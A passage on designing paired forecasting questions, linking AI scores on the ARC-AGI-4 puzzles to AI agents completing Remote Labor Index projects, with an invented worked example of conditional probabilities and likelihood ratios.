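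A 50% threshold avoids the floor and the ceiling, where scores are least informative about ability. The question should open only after ARC Prize has published the scoring rules, because tasks that require invention may not have a percentage score or use a harness like the current one.

The forecaster should pair the puzzle question with one about real work, such as whether an AI agent will complete at least 50% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028. This question should also fix the set of projects, the use of human judges, and the budget, for example at $150 per project. The later date leaves time for an ability that first appears in the puzzles to show up in paid work.

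Each forecaster would give two probabilities for the work question, one if a model reaches 50% on ARC-AGI-4 and one if none does. If the two are equal, the forecaster believes the puzzle score doesn't help predict the answer to the work question. As an invented example, if the probabilities were 60% and 45%, and the forecaster saw a 50% chance that a model would reach the threshold, the hit rate would be 0.57, the false-alarm rate 0.42 and the likelihood ratio about 1.4.

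Researchers would need many questions, covering several tests and deadlines, rather than one pair of outcomes to show whether 60% was a better forecast than 70%. They could also ask for the two probabilities assuming that Epoch's general index reaches the same stated level in both cases. Any remaining difference would show how much the forecaster expects the puzzles to add to what general progress in AI already reveals about work.
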